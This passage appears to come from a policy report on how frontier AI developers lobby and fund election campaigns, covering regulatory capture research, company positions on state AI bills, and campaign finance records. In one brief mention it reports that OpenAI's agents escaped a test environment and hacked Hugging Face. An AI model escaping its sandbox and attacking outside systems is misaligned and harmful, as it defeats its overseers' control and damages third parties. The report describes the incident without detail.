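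The claim about missions is weaker because it covers only some developers. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic makes a similar commitment. Both are organized as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, but the public cannot sue to enforce that duty. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations.

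If a public mission raised the standard, Meta would face a lower one than Anthropic because it has promised less. A mission should therefore count only under the consistency test. It should not affect how much a company has to disclose or how it may treat its critics.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. In his model, established firms seek strict rules, such as licenses, that keep newcomers out. Later writers extended the idea to firms that weaken or prevent rules. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades a legislature to pass a good law, or when a bad law passes without industry influence.

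An accusation of capture therefore depends on a view about good policy. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews. Fair-minded people could disagree about whether capture had happened, so it is a poor test of a company's conduct. The case for a higher standard requires only that developers have the means and motive to attempt capture.

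Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, and to academics and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

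| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or supplying the computing power it needs, in ways that favor industry's questions and views |
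| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about AI systems, or publicizing only the flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing the press, which in turn influences officials |

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) likewise argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. He also points out that many other interests influence regulators, so it is fair to look for capture by groups other than companies.

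Most of the experts interviewed did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample was small and did not include the developers' side, and the results are now old for this subject. Only four experts thought donations were an important channel of influence, and another expected them to become one, but this was two years before large amounts of AI money went into the 2026 elections.

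Birhane, Angius and colleagues present a more alarming picture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), which lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common groups of mechanisms included attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. But the count depends heavily on how they chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Before discussing their differences, each article's two coders agreed completely on 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35.

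The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes public complaints about unfair rules, which any citizen may make, and breaking the law, which is misconduct but not necessarily capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs, so their count cannot support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested a narrower idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators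 this way through public comments alone. They also note that the result is in tension with industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

The result is useful, but it is weaker evidence about frontier developers than it seems. The businesses came from many industries, and the researchers counted citations. A frontier developer's advantage over everyone else lies in its descriptions of its own unpublished tests, and those descriptions may cite nothing.

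None of these studies shows that companies caused a particular AI law to fail the public, but they do show that developers have many ways to try, some of which leave little public trace. Waiting for proof would be a mistake, because by then the rules would be in force and the officials who should fix them might be under the industry's influence.

### The right to speak

The First Amendment protects speech and the right to petition the government, and the Supreme Court has applied it to corporations in cases such as *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), on ballot campaigns, and *Citizens United*. Criticizing a company for lobbying can therefore look like criticizing it for using its constitutional rights.

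The First Amendment limits what the government may do, but it does not protect a company from the judgment of its customers, employees or neighbors, whose criticism is also free speech. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Railroads had paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and disguised it as the work of independent groups. The Court held that antitrust law did not forbid the campaign, but said the technique fell far short of accepted ethical standards.

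The objection has more force against disclosure, because anonymity can protect people with unpopular views. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped a hostile state government from obtaining the NAACP's membership list. A developer might also fear reprisals from officials it opposes. But a company that spends millions of dollars to help elect or defeat those officials is much less vulnerable than the members of a persecuted group, and voters have a strong interest in knowing about the spending. *Citizens United* itself upheld disclosure rules for election advertising.

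The objection would be even stronger if legislators tried to make the standards law. A statute limiting how harshly companies could criticize an opponent would probably be unconstitutional, and should be. The restraint test is safer as a basis for public criticism than as law.

### When rivals do not hold back

A developer might accept all this and still say that acting alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 for its $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network: "We don’t want to sit on the sidelines while these policies are developed." According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), Leading the Future was then planning to spend $125 million that year on electing allies who favored lighter regulation. If companies that wanted stricter rules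 had stayed out, the other side would have faced much less opposition.

This is a good argument for taking part, which the codes allow, but it does not justify secrecy or unfair attacks. Anthropic announced its gift under its own name and later said that its contributions to the group could not be used to influence candidates' elections (Anthropic, 2026). Opponents can use a disclosed donor's name against the cause, but that harm is small compared with the harm of not taking part.

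Restraint toward critics is harder to defend on these grounds, because a false or frightening attack may work where an honest answer would fail. A developer could say that the stakes for humanity excuse such an attack, but its rivals can say the same about medical progress or competition with China, and then nobody has a reason to stop.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes a similar argument about nations. Abiri argues that when governments drop safety rules for fear of losing the AI race, they all become less secure. His reply applies only partly to companies, because it relies on technical leads in AI disappearing within months, and a company that wins a political fight may benefit from the resulting law for decades. The danger of escalation does apply to companies. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that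 the group had raised $20 million of that total in ten days, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against spending by pro-AI super PACs.

Outspending the other side was also a less reliable way to win than the objection suggests. Alex Bores lost although the Public First network spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

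A company that says competition forces it to act as it does can also support rules that bind everyone. For example, a developer that blames competition for its hidden political spending should be willing to back a law that requires its competitors to disclose theirs.

### Does "responsible" mean "in favor of regulation"?

The last objection is that people who want stricter AI rules will call a company responsible whenever it agrees with them. Two hypothetical companies show whether the tests have this bias.

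Alder opposes a bill that would require outside evaluation of frontier models. It explains on its website that it doubts the evaluators' competence and fears leaks of its technology. It gives $10 million to a super PAC, announces the gift the same week and publishes what it pays its trade association. When a nonprofit attacks its position, Alder sends an executive to debate the nonprofit's director and releases the test results they disagree about.

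Birch publicly supports the bill. It also spends $10 million, but through a 501(c)(4) that does not name its donors. The group runs advertisements claiming that the bill's leading opponent takes money from a foreign government, which Birch knows is false.

Alder passes the tests of disclosure and restraint, and Birch fails both. Birch fails on restraint because it has spread a claim it knows to be false instead of answering its opponent. The two companies are closer on consistency, because Birch's hidden money supports the same bill as its public statements. Birch falls behind on that test only if it also claims to value openness, since its secret fund would contradict that claim. The tests therefore favor Alder, the company that opposes regulation.

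The tests do not show that Alder is right about the bill. If outside evaluation would have prevented a disaster, Alder's honest campaign could do far more harm than Birch's dishonest one. The tests also do not measure how safe either company's systems are or settle whether any company should be able to spend $10 million on a single bill. Someone who cares only about the outcome might reasonably prefer that Birch win. But Birch's methods would work just as well for a terrible bill, and they make it harder for voters and legislators to tell a good bill from a terrible one.

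Critics may still apply the tests unevenly by looking harder for misconduct on the side they oppose. One check is to imagine that the company had done the same thing for the opposite cause. Anyone who objects to an attack advertisement from Leading the Future should object to the same advertisement from Public First.

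## Does the lobbying match what the companies say about safety?

A frontier developer that has called for AI regulation can oppose a particular AI bill without contradicting itself, because the bill may be a bad one. Counting the bills a company supported and opposed is therefore a poor test of consistency. For each bill, an outsider needs to know what the company had already said it wanted and when, what it did about the bill in public and in private, and what reason it gave.

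A company's reason for opposing a bill is usually the most revealing part of its position. If it objects to a 72-hour reporting deadline, legislators can lengthen the deadline. If it objects that AI changes too quickly to regulate, or that some other government should do it, redrafting won't help, because the objection applies to almost any binding rule those legislators could write. Such an objection may be sincere and even correct, but the company has to show where it would accept a binding rule. A developer that says only Congress should regulate frontier AI is consistent if it also works for a binding federal law, but its support for regulation means little if it merely asks Congress to block state laws.

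Companies' private political activity is the hardest to establish, because lobbying reports list bills without the company's position on them. The best evidence is the letters companies wrote to legislators and governors, though these don't show what lobbyists said in meetings. Accounts from journalists and opponents fill some of that gap, but the opponents have their own interests.

### Positions on the main measures

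"Unclear" in the table marks a measure on which the company took no prominent public position.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for powerful models (2023) | Proposed them | Proposed compulsory safety tests | Preferred existing agencies to a new regulator | Did not propose them |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought amendments, then judged it probably worthwhile | Opposed | Opposed |
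| Code of practice under the EU AI Act (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Refused |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Sought an exemption; asked for a stricter law in 2026 | Endorsed | No open opposition | No open opposition |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Pushed for a text closer to California's; now supports it | Welcomed the final law | Unclear | Unclear |
| Illinois's SB 3444, a liability shield (2026) | Testified for the bill, then disowned the shield | Backed a different bill | Unclear | Unclear |
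| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Federal preemption | Wants it once a federal safety law exists | Opposed the 2025 moratorium | Asked for it | Lobbied for the 2025 moratorium |
| White House accord (2026) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. These positions can be consistent, because Altman mainly had future systems in mind, while the EU's category would have covered products OpenAI already sold. Strict rules for future products and light rules for current ones would also serve OpenAI's commercial interests.

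OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill. Google and Meta had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and within months both were opposing a bill that would have made such frameworks compulsory. Meta's reason met the test of specificity better than OpenAI's did, because it addressed the bill's text. Meta argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with openly released models, which was a real problem for a company that gave its models away.

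Meta has otherwise preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements. It refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which gives developers a recognized way to comply with the binding AI Act, but it signed the White House accord, which no court can enforce.

Scott Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their views on SB 53, and most of the industry stayed neutral in public, according to Project Liberty, which campaigns on technology policy. Public neutrality is weak evidence that a company does not oppose the bill, because its trade association may still be lobbying against it.

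The record is clearer on preemption. In March 2025, Google asked the White House to override state laws on frontier AI. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. It would have blocked state rules without putting any federal safety duties in their place, so a preference for national over state regulation cannot alone explain a company's support for it.

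All four companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026, with Greg Brockman signing for OpenAI. The signatories agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to prevent their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Signing a voluntary pledge is poor evidence that a company would accept the same duties in law. OpenAI and Anthropic had given better evidence in May, when they endorsed an Illinois bill that made audits compulsory.

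### OpenAI: from "oppose" to "reverse federalism"

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on August 21, 2024 to oppose SB 1047. He praised the bill's aim but argued that national security and competition with China required federal regulation of frontier models "rather than a patchwork of state laws" (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon objected to the enforcement powers of California's attorney general and a new state board only because they were state bodies. The same argument applies to every state law on frontier safety, including the three that OpenAI now supports.

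Kwon's argument would have been consistent if OpenAI had been pursuing a binding federal law at the time. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, which, as he described them, would have backed a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research resources and strengthened the AI workforce. None put a safety duty on developers, by his description. According to Nguyen's *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025 for freedom from state laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. In this period OpenAI supported federal regulation in principle but asked for little of it.

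SB 53 is the most disputed case. On August 11, 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) did not name SB 53, but he asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU code or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models.

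Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of trying to "gut" SB 53, which Encode had helped draft. OpenAI subpoenaed him during the dispute. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the harmonization argument a sophisticated attempt at "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI wanted to choose the easiest set of rules.

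The request to recognize the EU code can fairly be called harmonization. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current state law, so a developer that followed them would do most of what California wanted. But Lehane asked for credit for signing the code, and the code sends much of its reporting to European officials, not to the Californian public.

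The request to recognize federal agreements is much harder to defend. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI was a voluntary commitment to let the government evaluate capabilities that matter for national security. It was not a substitute for the main duties in SB 53, which are to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. If California had granted the request, OpenAI could have met the state's requirements by pointing to an agreement it had already made.

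Kwon's statement was therefore true in a narrow sense but misleading. OpenAI did not send Newsom a letter marked "oppose", as it had sent Wiener the year before, but it did ask for a change that would have excused it from most of the bill. California did not grant it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI lobbied against the legislation, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, also says OpenAI had opposed it. Saying that OpenAI tried to exempt itself from the bill is more exact than saying that it did or did not oppose it.

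Lehane has since described his aim more openly. With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI now wants several large states to pass matching laws that add up to a national standard, a plan he calls "reverse federalism". In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he said that California and New York were going to regulate anyway and that the question was "what kind" of regulation. He also said OpenAI had been especially successful in shaping the two states' laws through their governors, which may explain why his 2025 letter went to Newsom.

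Politico reports that both laws largely reflect OpenAI's preferences, with few penalties and little new liability. Calvin says OpenAI weakened the RAISE Act by pressing Governor Hochul to bring it closer to California's law. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one company had engineered his decisions. CSIS notes that the original RAISE Act would have required outside evaluation and that fierce opposition led to the requirement's removal. It does not attribute that opposition to OpenAI.

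In Illinois, OpenAI initially testified in support of SB 3444. The bill would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) called this a very low bar. A developer that was careless but not reckless could have escaped liability by publishing the reports.

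In May OpenAI disowned the liability shield. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI had supported SB 3444 as a step toward common standards and had been "silent on the provision", which some people had taken as an endorsement. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), which printed her testimony, described OpenAI as backtracking. Her explanation is possible but weak. The shield was the best-known part of the bill, and a company that supports a bill without reservation can expect people to assume it supports the main provision. The press had reported OpenAI's support by April 10, so OpenAI also took about a month to correct the supposed misunderstanding in the legislature.

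OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed SB 315 before the legislature passed it, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law requires an annual independent audit of each developer's safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Calvin, who had expected OpenAI to push for a version without audits, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised and that Illinois looked "like a deliberate reset".

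In June OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supports SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It also calls for a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, and for preemption of state laws on the same risks once that law is in place. This preemption is much more limited than the 2025 moratorium, and it is the first of these positions to meet the test that Kwon's 2024 argument failed. The agenda does not mention that OpenAI fought SB 1047 on grounds that would also have ruled out the three laws it now supports. One of its five guiding principles is "adaptability", which includes being prepared to update positions. No change of position could conflict with that principle, so it cannot be used to test consistency.

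OpenAI went further in August, the month after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It asked California to add to SB 53 stronger cybersecurity requirements and a duty to monitor models for serious incidents while developers are still training and evaluating them. Darren Kimura, whose company specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors, but said the protections might also be necessary. The moat argument is weak as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though it would become stronger if legislators lowered that threshold.

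### Anthropic: a friend of regulation with amendments

Anthropic presents itself as the developer that wants to be regulated. In a July 23, 2024 letter on SB 1047 headed "support if amended", it promised its support only if legislators made every change it listed (Anthropic, 2024).

Anthropic mainly objected that California could sue a developer over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. It wanted the state to require developers to publish a safety framework and be honest about following it, but to let them decide its contents. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the framework when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

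These reasons were specific to the text, and Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, offered a binding alternative. But they are in tension with Anthropic's earlier position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate in July 2023 that new models should have to pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before release. Anthropic explained that applying its own framework to a product for the first time had exposed many ambiguities, and that it feared early rules would lock in poor practices. This is plausible, but it still left Anthropic arguing both that companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that they should decide for themselves which precautions to take.

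Several of the amendments served Anthropic's commercial interests as well as its stated aims.

| What Anthropic asked for | Its reason | How it also helped Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Few state lawsuits before harm occurs | Nobody yet knows which precautions work | Less legal risk |
| No rule on uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Unrelated to catastrophic risk | Freedom to negotiate as both a buyer and a seller |
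| Narrower whistleblower protection, with contractors excluded | The draft could encourage leaks unrelated to safety | Better protection for company secrets |
| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | A short deadline distracts the people responding | More time before the state finds out |
| No criminal penalties or references to perjury | Not essential to the bill's aims | Less personal risk for its staff |
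| Securing a dangerous model instead of deleting it | Deletion destroys a costly asset | Protection for its most valuable property |

Some of these requests were reasonable, and Anthropic was open about its interest in at least some of them. But a reader who trusted Anthropic's stated purpose, to preserve the bill's "safety core", might not notice how many of the cuts would benefit Anthropic. The request on whistleblowers is the hardest to reconcile with that purpose, since an employee may be the only person who can tell the state about a danger the company did not anticipate in its framework.

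Anthropic also asked for developers to share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in their framework contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model. This would have cost Anthropic money, and it is close to the opposite of the Illinois shield. Critics doubted that liability after the fact was enough, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* found the plan to wait for "actual catastrophes" particularly concerning. The concern is reasonable, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it anyway.

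Legislators accepted many of the changes, and Wiener said the amendments had taken Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, but left the whistleblower clauses and the reporting deadline unchanged. On August 21, the same day as Kwon's letter, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", added that it was not certain, and listed its remaining concerns. It never asked him to sign, so Astral Codex Ten is generous in counting this as support, but Anthropic was much closer to supporting the bill than OpenAI, Google or Meta.

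Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 without conditions on September 8, 2025, days before the legislature passed it. It said it preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. In 2024, Kwon had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same preference.

Endorsing the bill also required little change from Anthropic, which noted that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Anthropic added that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. A law that requires competitors to do what a company already does benefits that company, and it may benefit the public for the same reason. Anthropic's list of possible improvements included more detail about safety tests and authority for regulators to update the rules, but not the outside evaluation that legislators had added to the bill in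 July and later dropped.

CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI and found that Anthropic's 2025 proposal for legislation was one of the two least demanding, and the only one without security measures to protect models from theft. CSIS called the omission surprising, but cautioned that companies may favor light rules because they want flexibility, not because they want less safety. Anthropic cites national security in supporting strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, but the limits also hold back its Chinese competitors.

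Anthropic's position on preemption has been steadier. Amodei called the proposed ten-year moratorium "too blunt", and Reuters reports that Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption. Both fit its view that states should act until Congress does. Its stance would conflict with its preference for national rules only if it kept defending state laws after Congress passed a strong federal one.

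### The evidence behind the letters

Developers often ask governments for evidence-based rules, but their letters contain little evidence that outsiders could check. To support his case against SB 1047, Kwon cited an op-ed by Altman and letters from members of Congress who opposed the bill, but no research. The only report Lehane cited in 2025 was OpenAI's own, on its economic impact in California. Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Newsom links to one research paper and otherwise relies on the company's experience. That experience is useful, since few organizations have tried to run a safety framework, but legislators have to take the company's word for it.

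The letters resemble the federal comments that Tran and colleagues studied, in which businesses cited fewer sources than universities, nonprofits and trade associations did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, perhaps because companies leave the legal argument to their associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The comparison rests on only 117 citations by businesses of all kinds. The study also covers only federal proposals, while the developers have had their biggest fights over state bills.

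### Correction or pressure?

OpenAI's 2026 position is much closer to its stated concern for safety than its 2024 position was. Under the Erb Principles, a company should take real steps to correct inconsistencies, so a genuine change should count in OpenAI's favor. Skeptics suspect that OpenAI was reacting to pressure.

The two explanations are compatible. The Erb Principles also ask companies to give stakeholders a way to raise concerns, and employees are stakeholders. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports, based on one employee's account, that OpenAI staff complained to the company's policy team about some of its political positions and confronted Lehane at a tense meeting in May. If OpenAI dropped the Illinois shield because its own researchers objected, the process worked roughly as it should under the Principles. It is less clear whether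 OpenAI will keep the new position when nobody is pressing it.

Four kinds of evidence would help show whether a company has really changed its mind. A company that has can usually say what it used to think and what changed. It also accepts disadvantages it could have avoided and takes the same position in places that get less attention. The strongest evidence is that it said beforehand what would change its mind.

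OpenAI's record on the first point is poor. Niedermeyer described its retreat from the shield as a misunderstanding, and Kwon described its attempt to get an exemption from SB 53 as harmonization. The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's positions involved any sacrifice. Abandoning SB 3444 was a small one, because experts already thought the bill unlikely to pass. Endorsing compulsory audits and asking California to require monitoring during training were larger ones. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it knew how burdensome such a requirement could be. But it made the monitoring request a month after the Hugging Face attack, when it had an obvious need to reassure regulators and investors.

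Anthropic changed its position too. In 2024 it worried that SB 1047's auditors might enforce vague requirements, but in 2026 it endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois. Its August 2024 letter, written less than two years before that endorsement, makes the change easier to believe. In it, Anthropic wrote that outside auditors could be part of a good law and that more prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". Kwon's letter, dated the same day as Anthropic's, gave no conditions under which OpenAI would accept a state law on frontier safety, so it doesn't make OpenAI's later change easier to believe.

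The most useful evidence about whether the companies' state and federal lobbying is consistent will come from Congress. OpenAI's agenda supports preemption once a federal framework exists. It calls for that framework to include government evaluations and an "independent assessment ecosystem", but not compulsory audits like those in Illinois. Congress could therefore pass a law that fits the agenda and overrides the audit requirement, the strongest part of Illinois's SB 315. If OpenAI lobbied to keep the audits in such a law, that would be good evidence that its endorsement of SB 315 was sincere. If it accepted the weaker law without objecting, the endorsement would look like a tactic for a state where regulation was coming anyway. Anthropic would face the same choice, and outsiders should judge it the same way.

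## Can the public see who pays for the political campaigns?

The public can see who the largest donors are, but much of the money is hard to trace beyond that. By the end of the 2026 campaign, Federal Election Commission (FEC) records showed that four people had supplied more than 90% of the money Leading the Future's super PACs raised. Before the vote, the records did not show who else funded the network's nonprofit arm, which firms made most of its advertisements, or who funded a committee that began advertising in mid-October. The money behind the rival network, Public First, is harder to trace to its source because the nonprofit at the top of the network does not have to name its donors.

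### The donors to Leading the Future

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) named Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz as the backers of its $100 million plan to support AI-friendly politicians. The exact amounts came out five months later, when the committee filed its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) with the FEC on January 30. Andreessen Horowitz's management company had given $25 million, Greg and Anna Brockman $12.5 million each, and Perplexity, an AI search company, $100,000. The report lists Greg Brockman's employer as OpenAI and his occupation as president and co-founder.

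The committee attributed half of Andreessen Horowitz's gift to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz, because election rules treat a partnership's gift as also coming from its partners. Each founder gave another $12.5 million in February 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's campaign finance tracker, put the network's receipts at $80.8 million in late November. The Brockmans had supplied 31% of that total, and Andreessen and Horowitz 62%.

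The network claimed more money than its filings showed. It told NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, that its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in the bank. According to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), the filings showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash. Pigman's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (2026) mistakenly attributed the $125 million to official filings.

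The two sets of figures would be consistent if the network's total included $50 million that its main donors had promised for 2026. The network would then have received about $75 million, and the $24 million missing from the filings would have gone to nonprofits that do not report to the FEC. Nobody outside the network can check whether this is what happened.

Half of the $50 million that Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give never arrived. In February, the super PAC told The New York Times that their second $25 million would come by the end of March, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that the couple "have no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. He did not announce the decision publicly, and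 the Times broke the news on September 30.

A careful reader of the FEC filings could have seen in the spring that the money was late. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses those filings, listed only the couple's first gifts as of March 31. But the filings could not show that Brockman had changed his mind. In mid-July, a month after his message to staff, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) still described the $25 million as half of a $50 million commitment.

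### From the donors to the advertisements

Leading the Future has left the buying of election advertisements to its affiliates. It funds American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which concentrates on Democratic races, and had given each $10 million by the end of February 2026. A voter who saw a Think Big advertisement could look up the committee, find the transfer from Leading the Future, then look up that committee and find the Brockmans among its donors. These records are public, but tracing the money takes two searches, and neither affiliate's name suggests a connection to AI.

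The public can most easily trace which candidates the money helped or hurt, because that information appears in the 24- and 48-hour reports. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million across 50 races. Half of that money supported Republicans, and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million opposed Democrats, essentially all of it spent against Alex Bores.

Donors are hardest to trace for Building the Future, a committee that the network formed late in the campaign to support candidates who favor data centers. It spent $2.51 million on Darline Graham, the Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. On December 1, four weeks after the vote, Transformer's tracker still listed no receipts for the committee because the tracker's figures ended on September 30. South Carolina voters had no list of donors to consult, though an informed reader could guess that the money came from the network's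 usual backers.

Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), discloses even less about its funding. Leading the Future reported giving it $500,000 in October 2025, and soon afterward Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign. Unless the group spent far less than it announced, most of the money came from later gifts or from donors it does not have to name.

The last step in the money's path is from the committees to the firms they pay. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed the networks' FEC records for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes his finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group for services ranging from advertising production to consulting. Think Big paid $21.3 million to Lantern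 Production Consultants.

The Lantern figure needs some caution because it is identical to Sledge's total for both networks' spending on the Bores race. It would also bring the two payments to almost $39 million, an odd sum to describe as "more than $30 million". The Summit Ridge figure looks sounder. It exceeds the $16.3 million that American Mission reported spending on races, which suggests that one company handled nearly all of the committee's campaigning.

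Vendors' names matter because a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC can carry plans between them despite the ban on coordination. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that the arrangement broke the rules on disclosing which consultants, pollsters and advertisers a committee pays. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the center, told The Intercept that the real vendors may not want the public to identify them. Leading the Future has told Wired that its tactics are legal. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint because it lacks a quorum.

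Leading the Future's own 2025 report is only slightly more open. It lists a pollster, a law firm and a compliance consultant, but about 70% of the committee's operating costs went to a firm called Prusik Partners, in entries that combine items such as legal fees, consulting and website services.

### Public First, Anthropic and Amodei

Anthropic was still Public First Action's only disclosed donor two months after announcing its first $20 million gift to the group, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). At the end of June, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond that gift, so up to $60 million of the $80 million the group said it had raised came from other donors. Reuters reported that Anthropic's total had reached at least $40 million by October.

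Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that sits above three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Even experienced reporters find this structure confusing. Pigman called Public First Action a super PAC and Reuters called it a political action committee, but either kind of group would have to name its donors.

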